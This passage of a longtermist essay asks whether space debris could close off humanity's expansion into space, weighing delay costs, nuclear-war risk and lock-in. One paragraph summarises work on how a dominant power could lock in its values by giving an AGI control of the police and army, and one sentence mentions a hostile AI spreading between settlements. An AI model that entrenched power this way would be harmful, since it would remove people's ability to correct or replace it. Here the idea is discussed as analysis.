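The same industry would also put more objects into orbit. If the number of objects that cannot steer grew tenfold, collisions among them would rise about a hundredfold, and a clean-up effort that also grew tenfold would fall behind. So operators would have to keep most new hardware from becoming derelict, by steering it well and bringing it down promptly.

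In the worked case, break-ups are rare enough to leave time for clean-up. With one new break-up every 14 years near 850 km, the world could spend a decade building lasers and expect fewer than one more there in that time. A cascade could create debris faster than it could be removed if satellites were packed far more densely and collisions came every few days. In Forethought's extreme cascade, with about four dangerous hits a day on a 10 m² satellite, no tug or orbiting laser would last long. Lasers on the ground would keep working, but all the debris in that scenario is smaller than 1 cm, which is too small for them to target, so drag would have to clear most of it.

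## Weighing the long-term loss: delay, lock-in and permanence

If debris ever did stop rockets from leaving Earth, launches could probably resume within decades or centuries, thanks to atmospheric drag, better shields and clean-up. How much humanity lost would depend on how much of its possible future lies beyond Earth, and on what happened on Earth during the delay.

### Why so much value might lie beyond Earth

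The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the energy the Sun gives off, and the Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a spacecraft leaving now at nearly the speed of light could reach any of about 20 billion galaxies, all within 16.5 billion light years of the Earth. Nothing sent today could reach galaxies beyond that distance, because space is expanding too fast.

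Slower craft would reach much less, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach about 20 million galaxies. They would have to survive for millions of years between galaxies and slow down on arrival, and nobody knows whether engineers could build such craft. But even if settlers never left the Solar System, nearly all the energy available to them would be beyond the Earth.

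In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom converts these resources into lives. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way, and assumes it has 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. At one lifetime per century, more than 10¹³ lives would be lost for every second of delay. If computers can run conscious minds, Bostrom estimates that the energy of one star could power 10²⁵ of them, which raises the loss to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

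An Earth with 10 billion people would hold one ten-trillionth of the supercluster's possible biological population. Anyone who thinks more good lives make the world better, regardless of where or when, will therefore conclude that most possible value lies beyond Earth.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that his definition doesn't exclude the value of animals, the environment or whatever succeeds our species.

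Neither definition requires anyone to die. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a civilisation that survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible state. A permanent closure of space doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because people on Earth might live very well. But if most possible value lies beyond the Earth, humanity would still have lost most of its potential.

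Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a comparable example, in which climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. Greaves suggests that anything about as bad as premature extinction should also count as an existential catastrophe. A permanent closure of space would count if extinction is bad mainly because it prevents a vast future there, but probably not if it is bad mainly because it cuts short the lives of people on Earth.

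A temporary closure fails the test because nearly all the potential remains when it ends. But nobody living through a closure could be sure it was temporary. Greaves describes the same problem for a dictatorship that looks permanent but might fall. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, people could confirm one only in hindsight. Defining it by the loss of most of the expected value would let them judge at the time, from the probabilities. A closure with a 1% chance of lasting forever would reduce the future's expected value by up to 1%, which would be a grave loss but far too small to meet that definition.

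### The cost of delay

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people today could cause or prevent would last for years or decades.

A simple model reproduces his figure. If a settled region produced value at a steady rate for T years, a delay of D years would lose a share D/T of the total. If T is a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1%, and a delay of 1,000 years would be about as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. The losses would be a smaller share if T were longer.

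Ord instead calculates how much of the region humanity could reach is lost each year. The region's radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. About three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable. The table applies both estimates to delays of different lengths.

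| Delay | Equally bad existential risk (Bostrom) | Share of reachable universe lost (Ord) | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500 million | 30 |
| 50 years | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100 million | 150 |
| 200 years | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 25 million | 600 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5 million | 3,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 30,000 |
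| 10 million years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 | 30 million |

Bostrom's figure covers starlight wasted while nobody is there to use it, and Ord's covers galaxies that nobody can ever reach. Adding Ord's loss to Bostrom's would make each delay only about 20% worse. A dead satellite at 1,400 km stays up for about 9,000 years, and even a closure that long would be no worse than a risk of about one in 100,000 of permanently losing humanity's future in space.

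The loss would still be enormous in absolute terms. On Bostrom's lower estimate, a delay of 50 years would forgo about 5 × 10²² lives, or some 400 billion for every person who has ever lived. That number is small only compared with the 10³⁰ lives that a billion years of settlement would allow. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopaedia entry on a forum for effective altruists, notes that writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from never expanding, although his paper used it for the loss from expanding late. Anyone who confuses the two will greatly overstate the harm of a temporary closure.

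Ord's estimate also relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Some evidence casts doubt on that model. If the expansion stopped accelerating, distant galaxies would stay reachable for longer, and humanity would lose even fewer of them by delaying.

### How long a closure would delay settlement

A closure might delay settlement by less time than it lasts, because nobody can yet build a settlement that survives without supplies from Earth, and much of the research needed to build one could continue on the ground. Ord notes that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. By the same measure, engineers could make up for a 50-year closure if they used the time to make spacecraft faster by one part in 100 million.

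The delay could also outlast the closure if launch companies went bankrupt and their engineers retired or died. A society that had lived without space travel for generations might lose interest in it. There is some evidence that interest can survive a long gap. For more than fifty years after December 1972, nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit, even though debris wasn't preventing it. Several countries still planned to send people to the Moon. A loss of interest would be permanent only if every later generation shared it.

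### Who rejects these calculations

Bostrom addresses his argument first to total utilitarians, who want to maximise the sum of everyone's well-being and count a happy new life as a gain. He assumes that future lives would be worth living and that their value doesn't shrink merely because they come later. He thinks people with many other ethical views would reach a similar conclusion, including those who value friendship, beauty or noble character, as long as much of what they value adds up across people and times.

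Discounting the future changes the result more than Bostrom suggests when he says that some discounting would not alter his conclusion. At a constant 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away is worth about one 21,000th of the same benefit today, so distant galaxies hardly matter. A 50-year delay would then reduce the value of expansion by 39%, far more than an added percentage point of risk would. Someone who discounts this way should care little about settling space in the far future, but should want to start soon.

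On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and a person who never exists loses nothing. If no one alive today will benefit from distant settlements, people alive today would lose only what they would have gained from space in their own lifetimes if it were permanently closed. Bostrom replies that there may be at least a 1% chance of medical advances that let some of them live long enough to benefit. Speed would then matter a great deal on this view, because others would die during a delay. But closing off space would not stop medical research, so it would threaten their lives much less than a general halt to technology.

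Other civilisations might also settle the parts of space that humanity never reached. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that if all life on Earth died out, there would be about a 50% chance of aliens eventually settling our part of the cosmos. If their civilisation would be as good as ours, the expected loss from a permanent closure would be about half what Bostrom's reasoning implies.

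### Staying on one planet through a dangerous period

A short delay does so little harm in itself that even a tiny effect on other dangers would outweigh it. If a 50-year closure raised the chance of extinction or permanent collapse by one in a million, the added risk would be 20 times as bad as the delay.

One such effect is the loss of a backup. Ord compares a civilisation spread across many planets to a species, which can outlive any one of its members. Humanity would lack this protection while confined to the Earth. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance per century of a disaster that would destroy everyone on Earth but spare a settlement elsewhere, and a 10% chance that a closure would prevent a self-sufficient settlement from existing when the disaster struck. A 50-year closure would then add a risk of one in 20,000, equivalent to a delay of 50,000 years. These numbers are illustrative, but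 even if the added risk were hundreds of times smaller, losing the backup would still be worse than the 50-year delay itself.

A Moon base that needed spare parts from Earth could not survive without it, so losing access to space in the next few decades would remove little protection unless AI and robots made independent settlements possible much sooner than expected. Settlements also offer no protection against threats that can follow people into space. Ord warns that ideologies and wars could spread between settlements as long as they remained in contact, and a hostile AI could presumably spread this way too. Refuges on Earth might provide some of the same protection at much lower cost.

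Asteroids are a smaller concern. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once in 100 million years, so the chance of one during a 50-year closure would be about one in 2 million. Astronomers could still find most large asteroids from the ground. Deflecting one would require getting only one spacecraft through the debris, and governments would have strong reasons to try many times.

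### Losing the satellites that watch for war

A temporary closure could also do lasting harm by causing a nuclear war. Losing the use of orbit would be enough for this, and that is far more likely than losing passage through it. Forethought considers the loss of arms-control monitoring and missile warning more serious than the economic damage from losing low orbit, which it thinks would be bearable. It notes that investors value the whole private space industry at about $1 trillion, roughly as much as Netflix or Visa.

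Debris in low orbit would threaten satellites that photograph military sites more than those that detect missile launches. Many American and Russian launch-detection satellites are in geostationary orbit or in elliptical orbits where they spend most of their time far above low orbit, so debris would reach few of them. However, the United States is adding warning satellites in low orbit, which debris would threaten. Satellites that photograph missile bases and submarine yards have to fly low to see enough detail. Governments could partly replace them with aircraft, inspectors and distant cameras, but rivals would have to allow the aircraft and inspectors.

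Suppose the loss of these satellites made nuclear war more likely by 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years, and that such a war had a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse. The added existential risk would be one in 100,000, or 200 times the loss from a 50-year delay. Both probabilities are guesses. Few researchers think a nuclear war would kill everyone, but it could leave survivors unable to rebuild, which Greaves gives as an example of an existential catastrophe without extinction.

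### A head start that lasts

The third way a short closure could have lasting effects is lock-in. MacAskill takes his definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The original situation need not last. If one country won lasting dominance, its government might change many times, but its victory would still have narrowed the range of likely futures.

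Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a dominant power could preserve its values with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. The power would train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in many places. As the AGI learned and changed, an original copy could check that its goals had stayed the same. Rulers would no longer depend on successors who might disagree with them.

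Space could make such control harder to undo. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill points out that a rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. The race might also be short, since he estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could launch small craft towards every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy.

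Even a short closure could decide such a race. MacAskill describes one mechanism, "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secure for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. Suppose that settlers on the Moon doubled their industry every year while debris held everyone else back. After ten years, the settlers' industry would be about 1,000 times larger. The sunlight that falls on Earth limits how much energy people there could ever use, but settlers who reached that limit could double their energy use another 31 times before they used all the Sun's output. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill names the Solar System's resources as one way for a single country or company to become more powerful than the rest of the world.

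Such an advantage might not last. A comment on the online essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that permanent dominance by one actor is unlikely because sending power and data between planets is difficult and radiation causes constant damage. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back*, a post on the same forum, argues that a government in the Solar System could not effectively rule settlements beyond the nearest few stars, so it might prefer to fetch resources instead of founding colonies.

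These objections count more against a lasting empire than against lasting influence. Settlers could keep the founders' values without taking orders from Earth, and MacAskill cares more about which values survive than about which regime does. But Ord warns that values might drift far over billions of years. AI that checks itself against stored copies might prevent this, though nobody has tested such a system for even one human lifetime.

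The first mover would need a self-sufficient settlement, enough debris to overcome everyone else's shields, and a lead that the others could never close. The lock-in would also have to depend on debris. A state that gained decisive power through AI on Earth could lock in its values without it, and MacAskill considers such a concentration of power fairly likely if AI progress is explosive. Even if the chance of all these conditions being met were only one in 100,000, and the future lost half its value as a result, the expected loss would equal that of a 5,000-year delay. Although unlikely, the first-mover scenario therefore deserves more attention than accidental closure.

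Rules about who may claim what in space would reduce the reward for arriving first. The most immediate contest is over the Moon's south pole, where the Belfer Center's *New space race* says early arrival could bring influence over later access and resources. MacAskill suggests that new international institutions should start with temporary rules, as did Intelsat, the American-led organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Negotiations on its permanent agreements started five years later. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* describes progress on debris and arms control as feasible. It found several hundred people working on space governance, but fewer than five studying its effects on the very long-term future.

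### The worked case

The war's debris would destroy at most one departing rocket in 2,800, so it would not delay anyone determined to leave. If fear and bankruptcies stopped all departures for 50 years, however, the delay would be about as bad, by Bostrom's reasoning, as a one-in-20-million existential risk. About 150 galaxies would move out of reach during those years.

The war would probably be far more dangerous than the delay. Countries able to shatter 200 satellites would very likely have nuclear weapons, and if the war raised the chance of extinction or permanent collapse by just one in 20 million, the expected long-term loss would equal that from 50 years without departures. For humanity's long-term future, preventing the war would therefore matter much more than limiting the debris it made.

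### The case against expansion

All these estimates treat expansion into space as good. The political scientist Daniel Deudney disagrees in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that rockets have already made the world more dangerous because they can carry nuclear weapons between continents in half an hour. He adds that settlers who learned to steer asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. As colonies became independent, they would have new reasons to fight and no common government to stop them. Deudney would keep satellites that serve people on Earth and strengthen arms control, but give up plans to settle space.

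The philosopher Émile Torres made a related argument in a 2018 paper on space colonisation and suffering. Settlers separated by light years would develop different bodies, cultures and aims. Messages between them would take too long for any government to keep order, and each settlement would have reason to fear a surprise attack. Torres expects this to lead to catastrophic wars, perhaps with suffering on a scale impossible on one planet.

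Deudney and Torres disagree with MacAskill mainly about whether attack or defence would have the advantage. If a star system is easy to defend, its inhabitants have less reason to strike first, and settlements could live apart in peace. Torres' fears are much more plausible if one fast-moving projectile can destroy a planet. Nobody knows which will be true, because the technology doesn't exist yet. Ord expects that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will leave our local group of galaxies unable to affect any other, so a war could no longer spread between groups. But that would be far too late to prevent early wars between neighbouring stars.

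The more weight someone gives to suffering, the more likely a good outcome has to be for expansion into space to be worthwhile. If the worst futures would be as bad as the best would be good, expansion is worthwhile when a good outcome is more likely than not. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, a good outcome has to be at least 91% likely. Some people with suffering-focused views would therefore see permanently losing access to space as a benefit.

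Others want to expand eventually but would welcome time to think first. Ord's figures support them, because a million years of reflection would put only about one part in 5,000 of the reachable universe beyond our reach. He also argues against rushing to the stars in *The precipice*. If the first division of star systems might last forever, that is also a strong reason to agree on fair rules before anyone leaves.

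### Would debris achieve what opponents of expansion want?

Releasing debris would be a poor choice for opponents of expansion, even by their own standards. A 50-year closure would prevent only about one part in 20 million of the suffering that Torres fears, for the same reason that supporters of expansion would lose so little from it. It would prevent more only if people changed their plans during that time. To prevent most of the suffering, someone would have to keep replacing the debris for as long as people wanted to leave.

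Debris would also deter cautious groups more than determined ones. A government that worried about safety might keep its crews at home, while a state willing to lose many robotic craft could shield them and send enough that some got through. If only the most reckless or powerful groups left Earth, expansion might be more violent than it would be without debris.

Deudney has another reason to object, because debris would destroy the satellites he wants to keep and make arms agreements harder to verify. Releasing it could also provoke the kind of war he hopes to prevent. Debris would not necessarily give people a calm period for reflection either, because they could still build dangerous AI or lock in a dictatorship on Earth. If governments agreed to postpone settlement, they would do better to close launch sites to settlement missions, because they could reopen the sites if they changed their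 minds.

### Debris and the Great Filter

Some writers suggest that debris has already trapped other civilisations. In a 1996 essay, the economist Robin Hanson argued that something must prevent dead matter from developing into civilisations that spread visibly among the stars, since we see none. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. It could lie behind us, if life or intelligence hardly ever arises, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours almost always fail.

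Hattan suggests in *On the Pressing Issue of Space Debris* that a debris belt may be the obstacle ahead of humanity. People trapped on Earth might use up its resources or fight over borders until they died out, and Hattan thinks countless earlier civilisations may have met a similar end.

To explain the silence, debris would have to stop almost every civilisation. If 1,000 civilisations in our galaxy had reached humanity's present stage, each would need a 99.93% chance of permanent confinement for there to be even odds that none escaped. Their planets would have different gravity and atmospheres, and some civilisations would probably use low orbits that drag clears quickly or regulate launches early, so it's hard to see how nearly all of them could fail in the same way.

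Debris would also have to block departures completely, and for billions of years. Even if everything now in low Earth orbit shattered, most rockets would still get through. A civilisation could wait 10,000 years for its debris to fall and then leave, a negligible delay compared with the age of the galaxy. Meanwhile, it could still send radio signals from the ground.

Hattan's version partly avoids this problem because the trapped civilisation dies before the debris clears. But war or exhausted resources would then be the main filter, and they would have to destroy nearly every civilisation during a fairly short closure. They could also do this without any debris, if they happened before a civilisation had self-sufficient settlements elsewhere.

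Other explanations for the silence need fewer coincidences. Life or intelligence may be extremely rare, or civilisations may be so far apart that none has reached us yet, which would fit MacAskill's guess that aliens might still settle our region. The silence should raise concern about a danger only to the extent that the danger would reliably stop civilisations. Because debris would stop so few, the silence hardly changes estimates based on fragment counts and drag measurements.
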